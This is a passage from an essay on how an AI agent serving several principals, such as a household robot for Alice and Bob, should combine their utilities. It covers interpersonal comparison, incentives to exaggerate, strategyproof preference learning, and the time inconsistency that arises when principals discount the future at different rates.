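Neither kind of scaling accounts for who has more at stake overall. If the robot's only options are to fetch Bob's painkillers or polish Alice's chisels, both methods produce a tie.

Harsanyi would compare the gains directly, as people do when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He writes the utility of person i as

U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

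where A_i stands for the person's resources and circumstances, and R_i for the psychological traits that shape their tastes. The function V expresses general psychological laws, so it is the same for everyone. Anyone who knew V could place Alice and Bob on one scale. We have to make do with estimates, which he expects to be worst for people whose background differs greatly from our own.

A designer who finds gardening dull might count one of Bob's units as worth one of Alice's, when it is actually worth three, and so wrongly choose X over Y. But a rough estimate is often enough. Here, Y has the highest sum whenever one of Bob's units is worth between 1.67 and 4 of Alice's.

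Many economists have doubted that there is a true figure for how one person's utility compares with another's. Even Jeremy Bentham wrote of adding different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). Lionel Robbins was the most influential critic. Other economists had argued that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor raises total utility, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has more. Robbins (1932) replied that this generalisation is about one person's valuations and cannot support a comparison between two people.

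Robbins's main argument is that no evidence can settle whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two observers disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another, they can ask that person or watch what he or she chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking A and B will not help, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined someone who insisted that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an "inferior" one. He wrote that we might find this hateful but could not show that it was false.

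Harsanyi answered that such comparisons are meaningful, even though they can easily be mistaken. On his account, the claim about caste is a claim about psychological laws, and whoever makes it must point to some trait that explains the difference. He conceded that some cases may be impossible to settle, such as whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. His reply is weak because choices alone cannot identify V. If we tripled V for everyone with Bob's traits, it would predict the same behaviour. Harsanyi needs a further reason to prefer one version, such as the assumption that people with similar minds have similar feelings.

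Later writers have looked for a natural unit. Yew-Kwang Ng, who defends comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proposes using the smallest increment of happiness that a person can perceive. This could mislead if people differ in how finely they perceive their own feelings. If the same improvement takes Bob through thirty perceptible steps and Alice through ten, Bob may have gained three times as much happiness, or he may have gained the same amount and perceived it in finer steps.

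The dispute matters less to a designer than to an economist who wants to keep value judgements out of science. Robbins allowed that a society may assume people have equal capacities for satisfaction, on grounds of convenience or moral principle, as long as nobody presents this as a scientific finding. In a later comment, reprinted in a 1997 collection of his papers, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". A designer who wants to add up utilities has to choose an exchange rate between them, and scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 is one such choice. On Robbins's argument, the designer can make that choice but has to defend it as a value judgement.

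### When one principal's stakes decide everything

Suppose a plan would give 99 of a company's 100 employees 1 unit of utility each, but the last employee reports that she would lose 100 units. An agent maximising the sum would reject the plan, because the total would fall by 1. Moore and colleagues call this tendency to favour small groups with very strong opinions "fanaticism", and consider it a drawback of adding utilities.

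If the plan would seriously injure her, rejecting it may be right. A harder case is a person whose preferences really are far stronger than everybody else's, whom philosophers call a utility monster. MacAskill and colleagues note that one might scale down this person's utilities out of fairness, even while accepting that the utilities are accurate. A 0-to-1 scale does this by limiting each person's effect on the total to 1. But the limit also applies to someone in real need. If 200 people would each lose 1 per cent of their range, their combined loss of 2 outweighs one person's loss of their entire range, which counts as 1.

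### Exaggeration and the price of honesty

An agent that adds up its principals' reported utilities without rescaling them rewards exaggeration. If Bob multiplies his utilities by 10, the agent chooses Z, his favourite. Alice can respond by multiplying hers by a larger number, and the two can keep outbidding each other without limit.

Scaling the reports from 0 to 1 stops this contest but allows another. Bob can report that X and Y are as bad as having no robot, which gives him 0 for both and 1 for Z. If Alice is honest, Z wins, and equalising the variance doesn't prevent this either. If Alice uses the same trick in favour of X, then X and Z tie at 1, and Y, which would have won with honest reports, comes last with 0.

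A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what any cleverer method can achieve. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to a robot that learns from demonstrations, requiring that each person have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When people care little about the demonstrations themselves, only two kinds of deterministic method meet this requirement. One restricts the robot to two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person choose. Randomising allows some others. For example, a coin toss could decide whether Alice or Bob picks the plan. Neither would then have a reason to lie, but the robot would never follow Y.

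In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a common way of training AI systems, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns what they prefer. They prove that if honesty is always each person's best strategy, then in the worst case the method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility, where k is the number of people. If one person decides, everyone else may hate the result, and if only two outcomes are possible, both may be nearly worthless. Ignoring the risk of dishonesty can be even worse, since they show that a single dishonest person can make the result of one existing method that maximises the total almost arbitrarily bad.

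Their own method reduces the incentive to lie by taking the median of what people want on each feature of the outcome. If three people want a feature at levels 2, 4 and 9, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the third person asks for 90. The average would jump from 5 to 32. With enough data, people gain little by lying, and the results approach the best possible total utility as the number of people grows. But the guarantee holds only if the agent can set every feature independently. Alice and Bob's robot cannot, because time it spends in the workshop is time it can't spend in the garden. With only two principals, a median also offers little protection against lying.

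Payments can make honesty worthwhile while still letting the robot choose the option with the highest total utility. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Fickinger and colleagues mention as one solution, each person pays for the loss that their report imposes on the others. Suppose Alice's and Bob's original utilities are amounts in euros. If both report honestly, the robot follows X, and Alice pays €3.50 because Bob gets €1 instead of the €4.50 he would have had without her. If Bob exaggerates enough to make the robot follow Z, he gains €3.50 but pays €7, the amount Alice loses. Exaggerating to get Y would gain him €3 but cost him €5.

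Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Payments also make money the common unit, and Peitler and Schlag show that total utility measured this way depends on which good serves as the unit. Suppose an hour of the robot's time is worth 3 euros to Alice and half a euro to Bob, and the choice is between giving Alice an hour and giving Bob 2 euros. Alice's gain is larger in euros (3 against 2), but Bob's is larger in hours (4 against 1), because 2 euros are worth four hours to him.

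Their main example compares a firm that charges students $20 and adults $35 with one that charges everybody $30. The single price lowers the students' surplus (the amount they were willing to pay beyond the price) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars is higher under the single price. On a 0-to-1 scale, however, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06 while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to 0.33, so with groups of equal size the total is higher under separate prices.

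People may also have reason to be honest if lying takes effort. When people teach a robot by doing the task themselves, anyone who acts out a false preference has to live with the results. Bob gains only half a unit when the robot follows Z instead of Y, so he will not mislead it if he would lose more than that by pretending. This doesn't always keep people honest. In a simulated grid world, Fickinger and colleagues computed how one person should demonstrate a task, given another person's tastes. Honesty was best when the other person valued something they both liked, but not when the other valued only something the first person did not care about. In a follow-up paper, they proved that people reveal their preferences honestly if they obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own work. To rely on this, Alice and Bob would have to keep doing a good part of the work they bought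 the robot to do.

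## What happens to the sum when principals discount the future differently?

Even if Alice and Bob report their utilities honestly and agree on how to compare their units, the robot has to decide again every day. If they discount the future at different rates, a sum that works well on the first day can lead to a very poor result in the long run. Pitis demonstrates this with an agent that can either work or play each day. He presents it as one person with two competing aims, but the example also fits two principals if Alice wants the robot to play games with her and Bob wants it to work in the garden. As in the streams valued earlier, Alice gets 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5, while Bob gets 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. Neither gets anything from the other's activity, and the robot gives each of them a weight of 1.

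| Plan | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play two days, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow, so the robot plays. The next morning it faces the same options. If it adds up the utilities afresh from that day on, it gets the same four totals and again decides to play today and start work tomorrow. This happens every day, so it never starts work, which is the worst of the four plans.

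The reversal comes from adding Alice's and Bob's utilities, since neither of them changes their mind. She wants play every day and he wants work every day. If the robot works on the second day instead of playing, Alice loses 0.5 and Bob gains 0.3, measured on that day, so the sum falls by 0.20. Measured on the first day, her loss shrinks to 0.25 but his gain shrinks only to 0.27, so the sum rises by 0.02. The robot therefore plans on the first day to work on the second, but on the second day it prefers to play.

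Foreseeing the problem may not help. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a "sophisticated" planner, who knows that she will add up the utilities afresh each day and picks the best path among those she would follow. In the example with Alice and Bob, nothing the robot does today affects what it can do tomorrow. Unless its later decisions depend on its earlier ones, it only has to compare 0.5 for Alice with 0.3 for Bob, so it plays.

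People differ a good deal in patience. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience was within countries. Spouses may differ too. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50 per cent longer than his, which gives her more reason to save.

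### Why no single discount factor works

The robot is not time-consistent, because the plan it judges best today is no longer the one it judges best when the later steps come due. Pitis proved that, under certain conditions, no agent can be time-consistent and also satisfy Harsanyi's premises, which are the expected-utility axioms (for each principal and for the agent) and Pareto indifference. The principals must be time-consistent too, and the ranking of futures from a given state must not depend on how the agent got there. The aggregation rule must work for any principals, however much their preferences and discount factors differ, and must not give any principal a weight of zero. There must also be at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

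The proof combines Harsanyi's weighted sum with the Bellman equation, under which a stream's value today is today's reward plus the discounted value of what starts tomorrow. Pitis had shown earlier that the expected-utility axioms and time consistency together imply a version of this equation.

Take two futures that begin with the same action today and differ only from tomorrow on. Let D_A be the amount by which Alice prefers the first future to the second, measured tomorrow, and let D_B be the same for Bob. Today's reward is the same in both futures, so it cancels out. If we write the agent's value as a weighted sum and then apply the Bellman equation to each principal, the agent prefers the first future today by

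w_A × gamma_A × D_A + w_B × gamma_B × D_B

If we instead apply the Bellman equation to the agent and then write tomorrow's value as a weighted sum, the amount is

gamma_agent × (w_A × D_A + w_B × D_B)

The two expressions measure the same preference, so they must be equal for every pair of futures. If Bob is indifferent between the two futures, D_B is zero and the equation reduces to gamma_A = gamma_agent. If Alice is indifferent, it reduces to gamma_B = gamma_agent. Alice and Bob must therefore have the same discount factor.

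In the example, some pairs of options leave one principal indifferent but not the other. Bob values one day of play followed by work for ever at 2.70, the same as a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of work for ever and a 10 per cent chance of play for ever. Alice values the first option at 0.5 and the lottery at 0.1, so to treat this difference consistently the agent would have to discount it at her factor, 0.5. If the lottery has even chances instead, Alice is indifferent, but Bob values the first option at 2.70 and the lottery at 1.50, so the agent would have to use his factor, 0.9.

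When all the principals share a discount factor, the conflict disappears and a fixed weighted sum works. Pitis notes that earlier researchers who merged several reinforcement-learning tasks assumed equal discounting without justifying it. If that assumption is wrong, the merged agent may miss the best plan. When rewards are Markovian, some policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal. In the example the state never changes, so it is optimal to do the same thing every day. The agent can play for ever if the reward for play is larger, or work for ever if the designer gives Bob enough extra weight. One day of play followed by work has a higher sum of utilities than either plan, but no Markovian reward makes it better than both.

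### A fixed sum is biased towards the present

Suppose two principals have equal weights and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. Their combined discount for an outcome t steps away is the average of 0.9^t and 0.99^t. Over the first step, this average falls from 1 to 0.945, so the pair behaves as if its discount factor were 0.945. After fifty steps, the first principal's discount has fallen to about 0.005 and the second's to about 0.605. The second principal now accounts for almost all the weight the pair puts on later outcomes, so the pair's discount factor from that step to the next is about 0.989.

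| Steps from now | Group's discount factor for the next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.965 |
| 25 | 0.982 |
| 50 | 0.989 |

The group is therefore less patient about the near future than about the distant future, which economists call present bias. Jackson and Yariv illustrate it with a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. The household can have 10 units of utility for each person today or 15 tomorrow. The sum is 20 for today's option and 19.5 for tomorrow's, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Alone, Constantine would take the 10 in both cases, while Patience would always wait.

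Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum shows present bias if everyone gets the same utility from a given outcome at a given moment but at least two people with positive weights have different discount factors. In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an outcome t steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe impulsive individuals. An observer who treated such a population as one typical person would conclude that this person was inconsistent, even though every member was consistent.

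### Jackson and Yariv's theorem and experiment

Combining the utilities in some other way does not generally avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv considered any smooth function of a shared stream of outcomes that respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one stream, so does the group. They proved that if such a function is time-consistent in their sense, it must discount at one individual's rate. If everyone's discount factor is different, it must follow that person's preferences entirely, which makes it dictatorial. The journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), concludes that whenever time preferences differ, every efficient and non-dictatorial way of aggregating utilities is time-inconsistent.

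The proof starts from the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 result. Under the paper's conditions, the group must discount the future by a single constant factor. If this factor differs from every member's, there are two streams that the group ranks in the opposite order from every member.

For example, suppose one member has a discount factor of 0 and so cares only about the first period, while another has a factor of 1 and counts all periods equally. The group uses the average, 0.5. One stream gives 10 units in each of three periods, and another gives 11, then 4, then 16. The impatient member prefers the second stream by 11 to 10, and the patient member prefers it by 31 to 30. But at a factor of 0.5 the first stream is worth 17.5 and the second 17, so the group chooses the stream that both members like less. An agent that averages its principals' discount factors can therefore overrule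 a unanimous preference.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. With a third member whose discount factor is 0.5, and a third stream that gives 12, then 4, then 13, majority voting produces a cycle in which each stream loses to another. The impatient and patient members prefer 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10. The impatient member and the new one prefer 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16. The new member and the patient one prefer 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13.

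Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of a group. In an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 subjects in six sessions each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three people. Each subject's choices affected someone else's pay, not their own. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) reports that three quarters of the subjects were present-biased and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

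The researchers used tokens of three colours to stand for three periods. A group member with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. In the main sessions, subjects saw only what each option was worth to each member. In control sessions, they saw the tokens and discount factors instead, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

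One pair of choices involved two members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third who got 80 whatever happened. The first choice was between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second. In the other choice, both rewards came one period later.

| Option | Payments to the three members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105, 105, 80 | **290** |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
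| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6, 130, 80 | **216** |

Someone who adds up the payments will choose the earlier reward in the first case and the later one in the second. More than a third of the subjects did this. Jackson and Yariv classified subjects by their answers to several such pairs, and only one of the 60 was consistent throughout. If the subjects had chosen at random, the probability that at least three quarters of them would be present-biased would be around 10^−28. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also tried to reduce inequality within the group.

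### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept that a group whose members have different discount factors can't meet Jackson and Yariv's conditions. But they argue that such a group can still be time-consistent, because those conditions require more than time consistency.

Their argument distinguishes three rankings of the same two futures. In the work-and-play example, one future is to work for ever, and the other is to play for a day and then work for ever. The *immediate* ranking is the robot's ranking today if the futures start today. The *advance* ranking is its ranking today if they start tomorrow, after a day of play. The *later* ranking is the one it makes tomorrow, when they are about to start. With fixed weights, these are:

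| Ranking | Work for ever | Play one day, then work | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.00 | 3.20 | Play |
| Advance | 3.20 | 3.18 | Work |
| Later | 3.00 | 3.20 | Play |

(The advance figures include the 0.50 that Alice gets from today's play.)

Millner and Heal define the three properties in this way, for all pairs of futures and all dates:

- Time consistency: the advance and later rankings agree.
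- Time invariance: the immediate and later rankings agree.
- Stationarity: the immediate and advance rankings agree.

If any two of these properties hold, so does the third, because all three rankings are then the same. But an agent can have one property without the others. A fixed sum is time-invariant, because it uses the same formula every day, but the table shows that it is neither stationary nor time-consistent. Pakhnin gives an example of an agent that is only stationary. Each day it applies a single discount factor to all future periods, but the factor changes from day to day, so the agent may abandon plans it made the day before.

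Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, meaning that the group evaluates streams in the same way at every date. They note in a footnote that, under this assumption, their notion of consistency resembles the usual one, in which the group doesn't overturn its plans. They prove that a group can't be stationary if it gives weight to people with different discount factors. Such a group must lack either time invariance or time consistency, and it can keep its plans by giving up time invariance.

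The experiment tested only stationarity. Subjects compared 105 tokens in the first period with 160 in the second, and then compared the same rewards with both delayed by one period. They made both choices from the same starting point, so the researchers never observed whether their ranking changed once a period had passed. According to Millner and Heal, in a test of time consistency, subjects would choose between two streams, the group would receive its first payment, and the same subjects would then choose between what remained of each stream. The 2014 results are good evidence about how people weigh others' competing interests, but they don't show that those people would have gone back on a plan.

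Pitis's impossibility theorem depends on a similar assumption, that the ranking of futures depends on the current state and not on the past. The work-and-play example has only one state, so there the assumption amounts to time invariance.

We can't tell from Alice's and Bob's own behaviour which property the robot should have, because each of them discounts at a constant rate and so has all three. Millner and Heal conclude that the choice is normative.

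### How the weights have to shift

The formula for time-consistent weights follows from a comparison used in the impossibility proof. Today, the robot prefers one future to another that starts with the same action by

w_A × gamma_A × D_A + w_B × gamma_B × D_B

Tomorrow, when the futures are about to start, the discount factors drop out and the difference is

new w_A × D_A + new w_B × D_B

For the robot to rank every pair of futures the same way on both days, the new weights must be in the same proportion as w_A × gamma_A and w_B × gamma_B. So at every step, the robot has to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor. Pitis and Millner and Heal both derive this rule. After t steps, if we scale the weights to add up to 1, the weight of principal i is

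w_i(t) = w_i(0) × gamma_i^t / (w_1(0) × gamma_1^t + … + w_n(0) × gamma_n^t)

Millner and Heal prove that these are the only weights that make a weighted sum time-consistent when the discount factors differ.

In the work-and-play example, the weights after the first day are 0.5 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob. Working for ever is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing for one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the robot starts work, as planned. These two values are the original 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.50 that Alice has already received, so the robot is still maximising the same sum as on the first day.

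By the third day the weights are 0.25 and 0.81, and the weighted sum is 2.43 for work and 2.31 for play. The gap keeps growing as a share of the total, so the robot never returns to play. Bob's share of the total weight rises from 0.50 on the first day to 0.64 on the second and 0.76 on the third. This raises the question of whether it is fair for the more patient principal to gain influence.

The shifting weights have another interpretation. Suppose the robot keeps its original weights but counts each person's utility from the first day onward, discounted back to that day. The past can't change, so it doesn't affect the choice, and each person's future utility gets exactly the weight in the formula. Millner and Heal prove that the two descriptions lead to the same decisions.

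Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, also derives this formula. He studies which plans are Pareto optimal for a group that saves and consumes together. To carry out such a plan one period at a time, the group has to update its weights this way, so the formula is a consequence of efficient planning as well as a condition for consistency.

Some evidence suggests that real households behave like this. Millner and Heal discuss a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, who strongly rejected the hypothesis that households have a single discount factor and fixed weights. They found considerable support for a model in which household members have different discount factors and their weights shift according to the formula. Adams and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of inconsistency, but the results are evidence of consistent plans under Millner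 and Heal's definitions.

### What the agent has to remember

With shifting weights, the reward for an action depends on when the agent takes it. Suppose the robot itself uses a discount factor of 0.9. The reward for a day of work is then always 0.3, while the reward for a day of play is 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. Play is better on the first day and work is better on every later day, so an ordinary planner can find the right policy. But nothing in the garden or the house distinguishes the first day from the second, so the reward is non-Markovian, even though each principal's own reward is Markovian.

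Designers usually handle such rewards by adding information about the past to the agent's state. Storing the full history would be impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. Pitis shows that one number per principal is enough. Each number starts at 1, and at each step the agent multiplies it by the principal's discount factor and divides it by the agent's own discount factor. A principal's current weight is its original weight multiplied by this number. Once the state includes these numbers, the reward is Markovian again and standard methods apply.

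Pitis explains the example by saying that the agent must keep track of past play. But with constant discount factors, it only needs to count the days. If a fault had stopped the robot from doing anything on the first day, Alice's weight would still have fallen relative to Bob's, and the robot would start work on the second day even though it had never played. The agent needs a fuller record when the discount factors vary with the state or action, which Pitis also allows. For instance, one principal might discount more heavily after an action that puts the future at risk.

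The agent's own discount factor remains open. Time consistency requires only that

new w_i × gamma_agent = w_i × gamma_i

for each principal, so a larger gamma_agent can offset smaller weights. If gamma_agent is 1, the weights on the second day of the example are 0.5 and 0.9. If it equals the highest individual factor, 0.9, they are 0.56 and 1. A third option is to keep the total of the weights constant. Alcalá shows that the group's factor is then the weighted average of the individual factors. In the example it is 0.70 for the first step and 0.76 for the second, and it approaches Bob's 0.9 as his share grows.

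The robot behaves the same way under all three options, because its choices on a given day depend only on the ratio of the weights. The difference matters if someone wants to compare how good two situations with different histories are. Pitis regards this as a normative question, leaves it unanswered, and warns against adopting a solution merely because it seems to work.

### Keeping the ranking the same every day

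Some researchers have looked for a way to combine different discount factors without making the agent's ranking depend on the date. Pitis mentions that there might be an objectively correct discount factor. The agent could then apply it to everybody's rewards, and a fixed sum would work. But the agent would be serving idealised versions of its principals, and Alice might not accept a robot that treated her as if she were as patient as Bob.

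*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) drops a different assumption, that the group maximises expected discounted utility. It considers a single reward that arrives at an uncertain time. Suppose the reward is equally likely to come today or in ten days. For Alice, whose discount factor is 0.5, this is as good as a certain reward in about 1.0 days. For Bob, whose factor is 0.9, the equivalent delay is about 3.7 days. The group can average these two delays, which gives 2.4 days with equal weights, and then discount the reward at a single constant rate.

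This method is stationary, respects unanimity and takes account of both people. If the reward comes a week later, both equivalent delays grow by a week, and so does their average. Mu and colleagues prove that, when everyone values the rewards themselves in the same way, every stationary rule that respects unanimity in this setting averages the delays this way. But unless one person has all the weight, the group violates the independence axiom, so the method gives up Harsanyi's second premise. It also applies only to single rewards, whereas a household robot produces a stream of them.

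In *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) proposed a cautious rule for a planner who gets conflicting advice about the discount factor. The planner values a stream at every possible factor, adds a larger penalty for less credible factors, and uses the lowest result. If the planner must also respect the advisers' unanimous judgements, only the factors they recommend can affect the result. The rule protects against relying too heavily on one doubtful factor, but Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that it is time-inconsistent and point to Millner and Heal's result for a planner who needs time consistency.

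## Should the more patient principal gain influence over time?

Shifting the weights towards the principal who discounts the future least lets the robot stick to its plans. If two principals start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the less patient principal's share falls to about 28 per cent after 10 steps, 8 per cent after 25 and less than 1 per cent after 50.

One defence of this is that the impatient principal gets early influence in exchange for late influence. Suppose Alice's daily discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.99, the robot can serve only one of them each day, and a day of its service is worth 1 to either. Having the robot for ever would be worth 10 to Alice and 100 to Bob. If they take turns, starting with Alice, she gets 53 per cent of her maximum and he gets 50 per cent of his. If Alice instead has the robot for the first eight days and Bob has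 it from then on, she gets 57 per cent and he gets 92 per cent. Both do better because Alice gives up distant days she values little, while Bob gives up only eight days of a future he values almost evenly.

A robot with time-consistent weights follows this plan if Alice's starting weight is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. With equal starting weights, Alice would get at most one day, since Bob's weight exceeds hers from the second day on. If the designer first scales each person's total to run from 0 to 1, equal weights give her 25 days. So whether the exchange is good for Alice depends heavily on the starting weights.

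### Ada and Bertha

Millner and Heal defend time-consistent weights with a story about identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who are single, childless and equally wealthy. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. When they inherit a fortune, a time-consistent planner and a time-invariant planner would both give each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of her share than Bertha. The time-consistent planner would let the original division stand, but the time-invariant planner ignores the past, so she would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada until their holdings were equal again.

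Millner and Heal expect most people to feel that Ada should take responsibility for her spending and that Bertha shouldn't be penalised for her thrift. One possible reason they give is that people may still draw satisfaction from past pleasures, even though their choices about the future can't reveal it. Another is that the date of the bequest may matter morally, as the natural point from which to add up what each twin has had.

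I find the story convincing for the twins, but it fits Alice and Bob less well. Ada decided for herself how fast to spend, whereas Alice shares a robot whose designer chose the weights. Alice's weight falls as time passes, even if the robot was broken throughout her eight days.

### The later self's objection

On the first morning, the days Alice gives up account for 43 per cent of the value she places on having the robot for ever. On the ninth morning they account for all of it, because the robot will never work for her again. She still wants it as much as she did at the start, and she can fairly ask why a bargain that suited her earlier self should bind her now.

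Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, describe an extreme case in which person A is patient and person B cares only about today. Every plan that respects the Pareto condition gives B nothing from the second day on. Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that a planner could stick to this, because after the first day there is a "significant moral tension" about whether to give B more. They add that in an economy with no end date, all but the most patient households "perish", meaning their consumption and wealth shrink towards zero.

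They also question whether B is to blame for being impatient. Parents' choices shape a person's patience, and several studies link it to socioeconomic status. If hardship makes people impatient, time-consistent weights would tend to move influence from poorer principals to richer ones.

A later self might instead complain that the earlier one used up too much. Caplin and Leahy (2000) argue in *The Social Discount Rate* that people discount the future too much, and that a benevolent planner would generally give future consumption more weight than they do. The published version allows for people who regret their past spending, and describes private choices as the most short-sighted of the Pareto-optimal ones. On this view, a planner should sometimes protect the later Alice from the earlier one.

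The twins' story is most convincing as a reply to the later Alice when the earlier Alice agreed to the exchange and received her share of it. If either condition is missing, the later Alice has a reasonable complaint.

### Principals who arrive later

Some principals were not there to agree to anything. In Millner and Heal's second example, a nation discovers an oil deposit that could fund public goods for generations. Some citizens are "Avaricious" and discount later generations heavily, while others are "Benevolent" and discount them little. In each period, the living citizens decide how much oil to extract.

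A planner could use a weighted sum of the lifetime utilities of everybody, whenever they are born. This rule is time-consistent, but it uses people's discount factors only for their own lives and discards their opinions about how much later generations should count. Millner and Heal think the living are more likely to bargain over those opinions, and that each new generation will do the same. If the mix of opinions stays stable, the result is time-invariant and, like any fixed sum, biased towards the present. Each generation then plans for its successors to be more patient than they turn out to be.

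Millner and Heal predict this but do not claim that it is right. Whoever designs an agent for such a nation has to choose whether each generation can decide afresh or must keep to the first one's weights. If each generation decides afresh, the agent will keep abandoning plans to save oil; otherwise, later generations will live under weights they had no say in.

### Why the first period decides everything

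A time-consistent agent never revises its ranking of the same futures, so its ranking on the first day determines all later ones. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and remarks that it is almost the definition of time consistency. It does little harm while the same people keep the same preferences, but once people change their minds or new people arrive, the agent is still following the original people's first-day preferences.

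A possible remedy is to count each period's decision-makers as a separate generation and add up the utilities of all generations once, at the start. Under strong Pareto, every generation gets a positive weight. But if there are infinitely many generations, the weights must shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, so a finite number of early generations has nearly all the weight. Pitis considers this "finite prefix dictatorship" not much better than the original dictatorship.

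How bad this is depends on how long each generation lasts. If each generation gets 99 per cent of the previous one's weight, the first 459 generations hold 99 per cent of the total weight. Those generations span more than 11,000 years for humans, at 25 years each, but about fifteen months for a household robot that counts each day as a generation.

Equal weights are not available either, because strong Pareto conflicts with equal treatment when there are infinitely many generations. Suppose that in one stream every odd-numbered generation gets 1 and every even-numbered generation gets 0. A second stream is the same except that generation 2 also gets 1. By strong Pareto the second stream is better. But each stream contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn the first into the second just by rearranging who gets what. An agent that cares only about what people get,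 and not about when they live, must rank the two streams equally. (The contradiction disappears if equal treatment covers only rearrangements of finitely many generations.)

Pitis illustrates the same conflict with a choice between work and play. A time-neutral agent, which ignores dates and maximises the long-run average value, will work for ever, and this is worth 3.00 to each day's decision-maker. Playing on the first day and working from then on is worth 3.20 to the first decision-maker and still 3.00 to all the others. The time-neutral agent therefore rejects a plan that would benefit the first decision-maker without making anyone else worse off.

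### Resetting the weights every N steps

Pitis proposes two compromises. Both rely on the fact that a decision-maker who discounts the future cares little about what happens far ahead. If the robot plays for a day and then works for 30 days, the first decision-maker does better than if the robot worked for ever, whatever it does after those 31 days.

The simpler compromise is to return the weights to their starting values every N steps. In the work-and-play example, the robot then plays on the first day of each N-day period and works on the rest. The first decision-maker gets 3.19 out of a possible 3.20 if the weights are reset every 30 days, but only 2.93 if they are reset weekly. That is less than if the robot worked for ever, so N can't be too small.

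The robot breaks its plan on the reset date, and everyone can foresee this. The planner who equalised the twins' holdings after ten years was in effect resetting the weights, so anyone who sided with Bertha should be wary of resets within a fixed group. Resets make more sense when new principals arrive, since the newcomers have made no earlier bargain.

### Letting old weights fade

Pitis's second compromise, historical discounting, replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one. The agent already stores a number y_i for each principal. After each step's usual update, it now averages the result with the weight w_i that the present generation would start from:

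new y_i = eta × (y_i × gamma_i / gamma_agent) + (1 − eta) × w_i

The number eta lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent is fully time-consistent, and at 0 it starts afresh every day.

For the principals with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and starting weights of 1, an eta of 0.9 keeps the impatient one's share from falling below about 35 per cent if the agent's own discount factor is 0.99, or about 29 per cent if it is 0.945. The agent's discount factor therefore matters here, although it made no difference to the agent's choices under fully time-consistent weights.

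Pitis tests the rule on a case where preferences change. At first Alice wants the robot to play every day, as before. Over the first ten days her preferences shift steadily towards occasional play, which she discounts at 0.9. Under these new preferences, play is worth 0.5 only if the robot has not played in the previous nine days. Bob wants the robot to work throughout. The first three columns below are Pitis's results. The last column applies the same rewards to the decision-maker ten days after the start, when the change is complete.

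| Eta | What the robot does | Value on the first day | Value ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | Plays 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | Plays 1 day, works 14, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 | 3.18 |
| 0.98 | Plays 1 day, works 50, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Plays 1 day, then works for ever | 3.200 | 3.00 |

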